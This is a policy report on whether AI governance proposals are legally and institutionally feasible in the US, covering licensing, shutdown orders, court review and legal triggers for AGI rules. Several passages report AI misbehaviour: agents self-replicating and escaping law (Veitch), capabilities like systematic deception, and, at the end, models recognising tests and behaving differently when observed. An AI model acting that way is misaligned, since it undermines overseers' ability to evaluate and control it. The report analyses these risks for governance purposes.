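# Legal and Institutional Feasibility of Governance Proposals for Advanced AI

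## Kinds of proposal and the law they depend on

Governance proposals for advanced AI are plans for how governments should handle the most capable AI systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The mildest would make companies publish their safety plans. Others would have the state license AI models, halt their development, take over the companies that build them, or put the field under an international agency. Each needs an official with the legal power to act, courts that let the action stand, and staff able to carry it out. Proposals often don't address these requirements. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that computer scientists propose solutions that may be illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.

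### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ, and US law has not settled on one. In December 2025, Congress used the term in a section of the annual defence authorisation act that created a Department of Defense steering committee to prepare for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section, listed in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), defines "artificial intelligence" but not AGI. The omission does little harm in a law that orders a study, but a law that made building AGI an offence would have to define the term.

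A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Legal versions of the term vary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on the term "covered frontier model" but does not define it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order left agencies to develop a definition based on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. A draft bill in Congress from the same month instead identifies developers by size, with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

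Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it acquires in training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can then run and modify the model without restriction. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but no order to the company will recall copies that other people already hold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the events that could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all, along with the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms.

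Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in operations. Lawmakers like it as a regulatory trigger (10^26 operations is a common figure) because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The trigger becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

### What the state would do

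*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, separates proposals that rely on existing authorities, laws or institutions from those that need new ones. This distinction is a large part of assessing feasibility. The table groups the main proposals by what the state would do and gives the likely source of legal authority for each in the United States.

| Proposal | What the state would do | Where the power would probably come from |
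|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Make developers publish safety plans, report accidents and admit outside auditors | A state statute or a new federal one |
| Approval regulation (licensing) | Forbid training or release until a public body consents | A new federal statute |
| Shutdown or pause | Order one company, or all of them, to stop training or withdraw a model | Existing export or emergency powers for some narrow orders; a new statute for a general halt |
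| Research classification | Restrict publication of certain findings, even by private researchers | A new statute on the pattern of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear secrets |
| Compulsion or takeover | Make a company put government orders first, or bring it under public control | The Defense Production Act of 1950 for priority orders; a new statute for ownership |
| International agreement | Accept common limits together with other countries | A treaty or other agreement, plus domestic law that binds companies |

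The table's rows overlap in practice. An audit that a model must pass before its developer may sell it is in effect a licence requirement. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that the textbook categories are malleable.

Approval regulation has had the most detailed legal treatment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out three points at which the government could require approval: before training, before the release of a model's weights, or before customers get access to the model over the internet. The scheme borrows from existing regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and production separately; the Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from preclinical research to monitoring after sale; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. Mark and Scher think that courts would probably uphold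 such a scheme for AI if Congress passed it, and that slow agency procedure would be the greater difficulty. They are less confident about research classification, because a rule against publishing scientific findings is a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before it happens, and courts accept those only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

International proposals combine several measures. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines domestic rules, an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led project with allies to train frontier models jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes moving in stages from chip tracking and information exchange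 to structured commitments and verified limits. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), plans like these all rely on verification technology, such as metering built into chips, that is not yet good enough for governments to use. A country could therefore lawfully sign such an agreement without being able to verify compliance.

### Legal, institutional and political feasibility

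That last case shows why it helps to separate three questions. Legal feasibility is whether an official or legislature has the power to adopt a measure and whether the measure would survive a court challenge. Institutional feasibility is whether a public body has the staff, skill, money, information and procedure to carry it out. Political feasibility is whether the people who hold the power would choose to use it. Guha and colleagues make much the same distinctions, but add technical feasibility, the availability of agreed engineering solutions, as a separate test. This report includes it under institutional feasibility, because an agency cannot enforce a requirement if no one can measure compliance.

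Proposals are often feasible in one respect, whether legal, institutional or political, but not in another. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court struck down the administration's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student loans because the statute it relied on did not allow the plan. There is no comparable doubt about whether Congress could require audits of AI models, but Guha and colleagues found in 2024 that no agency was well placed or funded to do them. Licensing would require a dedicated agency and agreed standards, which would take months if not years to set up, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. Koonin recounts in a Hoover Institution paper that Executive Order 14409 was a reduced version of a more ambitious draft. The president had withdrawn that draft because he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership, not because a court had stopped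 him.

This report covers legal and institutional feasibility rather than political will, which an accident or an election can change in a week. Even then, governments will still need to know whether institutions have the legal power and capacity to act.

### The order of US law

US law is a hierarchy, and a measure at one level cannot contradict the levels above it.

The Constitution is the highest law in the United States. It grants powers to Congress and the president and limits those powers, for example by forbidding laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Neither Congress nor the president can set those limits aside by ordinary means, however dangerous a technology is.

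Only Congress can pass a federal statute, and only a statute can create a licensing agency, fund it and attach criminal penalties to its rules. But Congress seldom acts. By June 2026 it had considered many AI bills, with what the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* calls "limited movement toward enacted legislation".

Agency rules fill in the detail of statutes and bind the public as law does. An agency usually has to publish a draft, take comments and answer the significant ones before a rule takes effect. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers that power, and describes two doctrines that have tightened this limit. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means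 instead of deferring to the agency's reading, though they may find the agency's expertise persuasive. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political weight. The student loan plan failed on this ground, and Mark and Scher expect that an agency's attempt to license AI models under an old, general statute would fail too.

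An executive order is a written directive from the president. It is quick and can direct the whole executive branch, but it is also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order also creates no new power. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that its legal force comes only from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from a delegation by Congress. Executive Order 14409, for example, invites developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, but by its own terms it authorises no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the resulting framework is voluntary in name only.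 If so, that is a legal difficulty as well as a political one, since a company that yields to informal pressure may have no binding decision to challenge.

The lowest level is a private directive to a single company. One form is the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a firm that it now needs an export licence. In 2026 the administration required Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A directive needs no public comment period and can take effect within hours. But it binds only the company that receives it, and its authority is limited to what the underlying statute or rule grants.

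### What courts can do

Judicial review is a court's power to examine a government action and set it aside if it is unlawful. The main law for challenging federal agency actions in court is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. A challenger must show a concrete injury of its own, which a company under a shutdown order could easily do but a worried citizen usually could not. The agency's action must also be final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Congress can exclude some decisions from APA review. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, so opponents of an executive order generally sue the officials who carry it out.

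Under section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a court with a case properly before it must set aside agency action that is unconstitutional, exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". When judges apply the ban on arbitrary action, they review the agency's reasoning and do not decide whether its policy is the best one. The agency must have looked at the relevant evidence and shown what the Supreme Court calls a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, and it cannot repair the decision later with reasons it did not give at the time. An agency may reverse an earlier policy if it explains why. Courts are sometimes especially deferential to technical predictions, which would help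 a regulator worried about an AI model's capabilities, but a two-line letter with no evidence behind it is vulnerable to challenge.

A full case can take years, so it matters whether the measure applies in the meantime. A preliminary injunction temporarily blocks the measure while the case goes on. To get one, a challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that no later remedy can repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. In a final judgment, the court decides who is right and may issue a permanent injunction or cancel the agency's action. Reports that a court has "struck down" a policy often concern only a preliminary injunction.

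The difference has practical consequences. One federal appeals court, in an opinion that The Jackpot quotes, overturned a preliminary injunction because the challengers had to win on several separate issues and had not shown that they would probably win on all of them. A challenger with a 70 per cent chance of winning each of four independent points has only a 24 per cent chance of winning all four.

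Preliminary relief is also fragile. *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government* (Yaradi, 2026) cites an analysis of challenges to the second Trump administration's executive actions, which found that by mid-2025 courts had at least partly blocked the challenged action in about 85 per cent of cases. The administration responded with 32 emergency applications to the Supreme Court and often succeeded. The government usually requests a stay, which suspends the lower court's injunction and lets the government keep enforcing its policy while the case continues.

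In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court also narrowed the reach of injunctions, holding that a federal court may generally block a policy only as far as needed to give relief to the parties before it, not for everyone in the country. The Court left open whether judges can still set aside an agency rule for everyone under the APA. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed 34 nationwide injunctions from before the ruling and found 14 still in force a year later. *CASA* may matter less for frontier AI than for immigration or federal grants, because there are few frontier developers, each can afford to sue, and a company that sues may want no more than an injunction protecting itself.

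A six-month pause might end before a court reaches a final judgment. Even if the pause was unlawful, a company could not recover money damages under the APA for the months it lost.

### The European Union and the US states

The European Union already has a general statute, the AI Act, which applies directly in all member states, so the questions there are mostly about how regulators interpret and enforce it. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are state laws. States do not need a specific grant of power from Congress to legislate on safety within their borders, but a valid federal statute can displace (preempt) their laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories trying out a variety of approaches, and notes that they and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

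The United States is nonetheless the main case. The leading developers are there, within reach of its officials and courts, and its orders, rulings and bills from 2026 can be used to test claims that were largely hypothetical before then.

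## How much legal detail the AGI debate needs

This body of law gets little attention in much of the debate about AGI. People argue about when AGI will arrive, whether anyone could control it and whether the United States and China will race to build it, but they say far less about which official could stop a training run, under what statute and with what staff. Critics with very different views of AI make this complaint, though there are serious replies to it.

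### The complaint

Some of the critics expect AGI soon and fear the result. Of these, some are certain that governments will intervene before it arrives, and others are equally certain that they will not. They often argue about nationalisation, but officials have many milder options. Officials could invoke export laws on technology with military uses, or ask a company to keep them informed, with an implied threat if it refuses. These critics have looked for an expert analysis of such options and found none, so people with no legal training guess how far the powers reach.

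Research had a similar slant. *Advanced AI Governance* acknowledges that more organised work had gone into describing the problem than into drafting concrete proposals. The gap has since narrowed. Mark and Scher's study of licensing and Belfield's package of domestic and international rules both discuss institutions in some detail. Researchers worried about superintelligence have also begun to propose treaties. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents one that draws on the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons agreements as precedents.

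Sceptics about AGI go further and blame the concept itself. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. In the institute's view, this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems already in use. It also argues that talk of an all-powerful technology makes some people's expertise seem irrelevant, such as that of nurses who have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents who have had to do the same over facial recognition in classrooms. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* describes AGI as "a thought exercise" that distracts policymakers from better-defined goals.

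Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Malone's news summary of the article recommends focused rules in specific fields over one giant AI law, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers handling AI and copyright. Such rules are easier to carry out because many of the regulators already exist and know their field. But these rules apply when someone uses a model for a particular purpose. A medical regulator has no authority over a training run for a general-purpose model, because the run doesn't belong to any field.

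Part of the sceptics' case is out of date. AI Now relied on the weaknesses of the models of early 2025, and on a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved so much since then that neither is a safe basis for policy. The objection that AGI is vaguely defined has held up better. AI Now cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to create $100 billion in profits. Two companies can use that definition in a contract because accountants can check it, but it would be useless as the trigger for a safety law, since a model could be dangerous long before it was profitable.

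Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart views of AI on two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology and give little thought to institutions. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit them. Two of the three had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a technology can be transformative and still "normal", as electricity was.

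Kapoor and two colleagues give an example from medicine. If someone predicts that AI will soon cure most diseases, a sceptic can reply that clinical trials take years. They accept the reply but then ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. Legal obstacles to AI proposals deserve the same treatment. It is useful to find that no agency has the power a proposal requires, but researchers should then ask whether Congress could grant that power, how soon, and what the agency would need in order to use it. Their work is so far mostly a research agenda, published to announce a new organisation, and it does not settle how much legal work any given proposal requires.

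### Whether a determined state can change the law

One reply is that today's statutes matter less than lawyers think, because the state writes them. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, makes this case in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Department of War (the Department of Defense) threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In his view, the Act's exact wording matters less than a sufficiently motivated government's ability to rewrite it, invoke emergency powers or take property that it considers critical to national defence.

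Some historical examples support his view. The USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly widened surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly over nuclear materials less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. If AI caused a disaster on that scale, a careful study of the statutes in force beforehand might be worth very little.

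But "the state" is several institutions, and most of them can block a proposal. A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical words. A committee chair can decline to take it up, and under the Senate's long-standing rules 41 of its 100 members can usually block it. The president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Removing a constitutional right takes an amendment, which normally needs two-thirds of both chambers and then approval by 38 of the 50 states.

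In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman was determined to prevent a steel strike and seized most of the country's steel mills. Congress had not given him the power to do this and did not grant it afterwards, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure in under two months. AI proposals that rely on a government's determination likewise need everyone with a veto to share it. A plan that assumes a united government should explain what would lead them to agree.

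Delay is the other difficulty. The forty-five days followed a mass killing on American soil, when there was broad agreement about who was to blame. In calmer conditions, the European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from a first draft in April 2021 into force, and most of the law's duties started later. jhallard estimates that a model handed over to the government would fall behind its closed competitors within a quarter, and he put the lead of US developers over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026. A new statute could easily take longer than either of those periods.

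Governments can also get their way through private requests, without changing any law, but legal detail still matters even when nobody goes to court. A company that depends on official goodwill may agree to a request, and officials may never need to name the statute they have in mind. The strength of the request depends on what the company's lawyers expect to happen if it refuses. If they think a court would throw out the threatened order within a week, the company can bargain.

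The value of studying current law depends on how soon a proposal would take effect. The feasibility of a measure wanted next month depends almost entirely on existing statutes, but for a settlement to be negotiated over ten years, those statutes matter mainly as a list of what new legislation would have to change. jhallard openly sets constitutional law aside and asks lawyers to tell him where he has overstated the power of the state.

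### Whether a public demand must read like a statute

Campaigners argue instead that lawmaking involves a division of labour. Voters and protesters set an aim, experts work out the options, and professional drafters (each chamber of Congress has an office of them) turn the chosen option into law. Requiring protesters to supply statutory language would silence most of the public. An early draft could also hurt a movement by tying it to definitions that may soon be obsolete and letting opponents attack a subsection instead of the aim. On this view, it is healthy for people to propose far more ideas than anyone drafts.

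Some of these campaigners also doubt that a ban has to be fully enforceable. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* calls for ways to prohibit research aimed at AGI and explicitly includes policies that officials could not strictly enforce. A ban that a determined researcher could evade might still deter investors, universities and most job applicants.

The ozone treaties show that a general commitment can come before detailed rules. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. The convention was still useful because it gave negotiators an agreed aim and a place to meet. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which named specific substances and set dates for cutting them.

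Nuclear testing shows the limits of such a division of labour. Campaigners in the 1950s wanted all tests to stop. The 1963 treaty banned them in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests lawful, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Campaigners were right to leave this technical and institutional question out of their slogan, but it largely determined how much of their demand became law.

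This reply also no longer applies once a demand specifies a method. "Governments should not allow anyone to build uncontrollable AI" states an aim, but "The president should shut down all frontier training by executive order this week" also makes a claim about presidential power, which can be right or wrong. A demand for a ban must eventually do more than describe the catastrophe it is meant to prevent because, as *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* argues, a rule defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the harm has happened.

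### Whether law could hold such systems at all

A more radical reply is that legal detail is wasted effort because advanced AI will escape law altogether. Veitch (2025) argues this from legal philosophy in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, describing two stages. In the first, companies operate lawfully or in loopholes and use the law to protect their profits. For example, they copy text and images from the internet to train models, and a court can decide whether this infringes copyright. In the second, the models begin to reason and act in ways their makers did not program. Veitch calls the result "a-legality", meaning conduct that is neither legal nor illegal because legal categories do not apply to it.

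Veitch's reasons are partly practical. Law guides behaviour by threatening sanctions, but an AI agent does not fear prison and has no reputation to lose. It can also copy itself or move across borders faster than a court can act. Veitch cites research on AI agents that run and manage their own money on blockchains, which are shared ledgers without a central operator. No single company could switch such an agent off. He thinks authoritarian governments would do no better, because their harshest methods also work only on people.

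Veitch anticipates the objection that law can change, as English law did when it stopped allowing husbands to rape their wives. He answers that controlling AI would mean giving up the legal foundations of a capitalist economy, including property and individual legal personality.

This goes too far. Legislators regulate horses by putting duties on their owners, and they can regulate frontier training the same way, because it now takes place in large data centres that belong to identifiable companies, with staff whom a court can fine or imprison. Tight control doesn't require an end to private property either. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government owned fissionable material and private firms could not own it until 1964, but the rest of the American economy carried on much as before. Veitch's argument is much stronger for copies of a model that nobody controls any longer. If he is right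 about those, lawmakers have to act while a responsible person still has custody of the system, which makes the details of existing law more urgent.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly similar minds. For example, elected politicians are less expert than central bankers, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's officials and replace its leaders. If the bank is secretive, the other checks still work. Rost expects all these checks to weaken together when an AI far more capable than its overseers runs an institution, because each check relies on people who can judge the institution's performance for themselves.

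He tests the idea on an imagined superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, using six criteria such as accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the system. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutional design might repair two of these failures, but the other two would need new political theory. These results hold even if the system is trying to do its job.

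Rost writes about AI that holds authority over people, so his argument applies only by analogy to officials who regulate AI companies. An agency that licenses models, for example, has to judge whether each one is safe, and if it cannot understand the evidence, it must trust the developer or another AI. An inspector who checks whether a data centre has stopped a training run needs to understand much less about the model. Rost's argument is therefore a stronger objection to proposals that depend on expert evaluation than to cruder limits on chips, electricity or computing time.

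He also distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial program that predicted reoffending, provided they received warnings about its limits. The program was a simple statistical model, but it was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrecy, which lawmakers can override. Much of what regulators do not know about frontier models may be hidden in the same way. A well-drafted disclosure rule would help with that, but no statute can make people understand a system that is beyond human comprehension.

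### A scale of legal detail

These replies rebut only some demands for legal detail, depending on what someone is about to decide. A supporter deciding whether to sign a petition needs less legal detail than an official deciding whether to sign an order. The scale below sorts proposals into four stages on that basis. It was devised for this report and is not an established standard.

| Stage | The decision | Legal work it needs | What can wait |
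|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Whether people share the aim | A check that some lawful measure could serve the aim, and that the wording does not commit supporters to something they would reject | Choice of statute, agency and threshold |
| Policy outline | Whether to develop the idea, and whom to ask for it | The official who would act, the source of the power, the most serious constitutional objection and the body that would do the work | Exact definitions, penalties and deadlines |
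| Draft bill | Whether to enact these words | Definitions, triggers, procedure, court review, penalties, funding and fit with existing federal and state law | Evidence about a particular company |
| Order about to be issued | Whether to sign today | A match between the law's conditions and the facts, a written record, proper notice and readiness for a court challenge | Whether a different law would have been better |

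A proposal may need more legal detail than is usual at its stage. If a principle depends on an unusual legal theory, its supporters should test that theory early. An outline of a policy that would use an emergency power next week needs almost as much work as the order itself. A plan to change the law should cover the route through Congress as carefully as the text, for the reasons that limit jhallard's argument.

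Lawyers can always find another precedent, so each stage needs a rule for when to stop. A workable rule is to continue legal work **while a plausible answer to an open legal question would still change the recommendation**, including what to ask for, whom to ask and how soon. An answer is plausible if a competent lawyer would take it seriously, which excludes theories that no court has shown any sign of accepting.

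The rule has two complications. Advocates may tell themselves that no answer could change their minds, so it is better for someone outside the campaign to apply the rule. Some questions also stay open however long lawyers work on them, because only a court can answer them. In that case the adviser should give rough odds and prepare a fallback, since another month of research would only delay the decision.

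A hypothetical campaign group adopts the principle that no company should release an AI model that the government cannot switch off. A volunteer with some legal and technical knowledge points out that nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, so the principle amounts to a ban on releasing weights. Many of the group's members are open-source programmers who would not have agreed to that. The group rewrites its principle to cover only models that companies run on their own servers. It doesn't go into further legal detail, because nothing about statutes or agencies would change whether its members hold this view.

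A year later the group writes a policy outline. It plans to ask the president for an executive order that would let the Commerce Department take a dangerous model offline for 14 days. A lawyer finds no existing statute that clearly covers a service for American customers, so the order would probably lack a legal basis. The group decides to campaign for a new law in Congress instead. Someone asks whether the Energy Department would do the job better, but the group leaves that question for later because it would ask Congress for the same law either way.

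A senator agrees to sponsor a bill. The choice of department now matters because the bill has to name one. The first draft applies to any model that "poses a danger". The drafters worry that a court would find this too vague, or would treat an order based on a model's answers as censorship. Lawyers disagree about the censorship question, and either view could prevail. Because the answer would affect the wording, the drafters keep working and settle on a narrower trigger, a government test showing that the model can break into protected computer systems without human help. They also require a hearing within five days of any shutdown, name the court that would review it, and fund 40 testers. The sponsor declines an assistant's offer to compare the maximum fine with those in 30 other statutes, because the comparison would not change any committee member's vote.

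Congress passes the bill. Some months later a model fails the test, and an official must sign the resulting order. Her lawyers check the order against the Act line by line and find a problem: the Act requires a test of the model in service, but the company replaced the tested version the previous week. They advise her to wait, and the testers work through the night on the new version, which also fails. No one can settle by morning the larger question of whether the Supreme Court would uphold the Act, but she would sign regardless of the answer. The lawyers add the new results and her reasons to the record, finish their reply to the injunction request they expect from the company, and send the order back for her signature.

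## Questions a proposal must answer and how to define what it covers

A lawyer can assess a proposal once its supporters have answered twelve questions. An order or statute that leaves any of them unanswered is likely to fail on that point.

| Question | What goes wrong without an answer |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | If the text says only that "the government" must stop a dangerous model, every agency can leave the job to another. |
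| Under what power? | The company asks a court to set the order aside, and the court agrees because no clause or statute authorised it. |
| Against whom? | A developer, its parent company and the cloud company that rents out the chips may all have a part in one training run. An order to the wrong one does not stop it. |
| On what trigger? | Companies cannot tell whether the rule covers them, and officials can apply it selectively. |
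| On what evidence, and to what standard of proof? | Each side produces an expert, and the judge has no rule for choosing between them. |
| With what remedy? | "Shut it down" could mean stopping training, cutting off customers or deleting the model. The company picks the mildest reading. |
| For how long? | A temporary power runs out before anyone has fixed the problem, or an order outlasts the danger and becomes hard to defend. |
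| Who reviews it? | The parties spend the first weeks arguing about which court may hear the case and how closely it may look. |
| Who pays? | An agency cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, so nobody runs the tests. |
| What if the company refuses? | A law without penalties is a request, and a company can treat a small fine as a cost of business. |
| What about open-weight models? | The order binds the developer while other people keep running their copies. |
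| What about foreign developers? | Domestic companies stop, and their customers switch to a service abroad. |

Companies' own proposals have gaps too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a framework that OpenAI published in 2026. OpenAI gave far more detail on displacing state law than on how to measure models, where to set thresholds or which institutions would do the assessing.

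Drafters can easily overlook the standard of proof, which can decide a case. In most American civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Suppose testers put the chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon at 20 per cent. An official who had to prove under this standard that the model would help would lose, although few people would accept that risk. Drafters can avoid this by requiring proof of a substantial risk and stating how large a risk is substantial. Without an agreed standard, the parties to the June 2026 export order argued about severity. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic answered that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases across the industry.

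The last two questions overlap, because many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes how the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July 2026 and Nvidia organised an open letter against them. A government can forbid companies on its territory to host such a model or sell services built on it, but it cannot order a developer in another country to stop training. A proposal to prevent training everywhere therefore also needs an international agreement or control over the chips.

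### Outcomes and precursors

The hardest part of a proposal to write is usually its trigger, the condition that makes it apply. Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025), a corporate lawyer, rejects such a ban because it could apply only after the outcome had occurred. She wants legislators to prohibit precursors instead, the measurable conditions that make the outcome possible.

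European law works this way in other fields. A data protection regulator can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and a manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was. For AI, Hernandez suggests holding a developer liable, whatever it intended, if its model has certain capabilities. Hernandez's examples, offered only as illustrations, are replicating without human help, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception.

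She is right about a ban on the outcome itself, but a legislature can also ban the risk of an outcome. Drug regulators, for example, reject drugs because of the harm they might do to patients. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October 2026, takes this approach. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Officials could use that rule before anyone was hurt, but they would need evidence for their forecast. Most of that evidence would come from tests of the same capabilities that Hernandez would write into the law, so the practical choice is whether the legislature picks the tests in advance or an agency picks them case by case.

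Her main precedent is nuclear arms control, with its precise limits: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These numbers support her argument less directly than she suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan inspections, and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the spread of "nuclear weapons" without defining them. Governments could leave the term undefined because nobody seriously disputed what a nuclear weapon was. AI negotiators could set similar numerical limits, but they have no agreed definition of AGI to put in a prohibition.

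### Whether vague terms are a problem

Hernandez was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, which asks whether a fuzzy definition of AGI matters when the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. For example, murder depends on what the killer intended, which nobody can observe directly, but courts still try people for murder.

She gives two reasons why AGI is different. First, society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, but perhaps not a wrong decision about AGI. Second, murderers face prison, whereas she expects an AGI ban to follow the EU AI Act, which punishes violations mainly with fines. The Act also prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, but not from developing them. Companies would then go as close to the legal limit as they could, as multinationals do with tax, and a ban they had "80% avoided", in her phrase, would be useless.

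The second reason concerns penalties more than definitions. A legislature could attach prison sentences to a vague ban, although American courts require a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. A stronger objection is that an official who wants to stop a training run must apply the definition to a system that does not exist yet, whereas a murder trial takes place after the killing, when there is a body and there may be witnesses. Vague terms can still work if people can get a binding answer before they act. American taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service to rule on a planned transaction, and a developer could similarly ask an agency about a planned training run. The agency would need staff who could answer within weeks.

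Commenters on the essay brought up the US assault weapons ban, in force from 1994 to 2004. One pointed out that its supporters had campaigned for it under a simple name, so "ban AGI" might also work as a slogan. Hernandez replied that the statute itself had listed models and features and limited magazines to ten rounds.

Another commenter thought the list of features was the problem. Many of them concerned how a rifle looked, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A manufacturer could remove a bayonet mount and sell nearly the same weapon. The magazine limit had a better rationale, because bystanders may be able to stop a gunman while he reloads. Both provisions were precise, but only the magazine limit addressed something that makes a gun more dangerous. A law that defined AGI by a model's internal design, or by how its maker advertised it, would repeat the mistake of listing bayonet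 mounts.

That commenter would rather have the leaders of the United States and China publish a list of forbidden methods, forbid any new method with the same result, and back this with the threat of force. Hernandez doubts that leaders would hold firm. People who worked on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI told her that companies had successfully pushed for successive drafts to be weakened. A third commenter would start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as knowledge improves, since waiting for an exact one uses up time. This makes sense if the law includes a quick way to narrow the definition. Otherwise, companies with harmless products would have good reason to fight the whole measure.

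### Compute, capability, revenue and intent

Most proposals use one or more of four triggers.

A threshold based on training compute would leave judges little to interpret, and an auditor can check a developer's advance estimate afterwards from the number of chips and the hours they ran. President Biden's 2023 order used a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. The order needed both because compute does not measure what a model can do, and a small model may be dangerous in one field.

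A trigger based on **tested capability** comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but it cannot stop a training run from starting, because testers need a model to test. The tests are also becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some models also show signs of recognising a test and may behave differently when they do.

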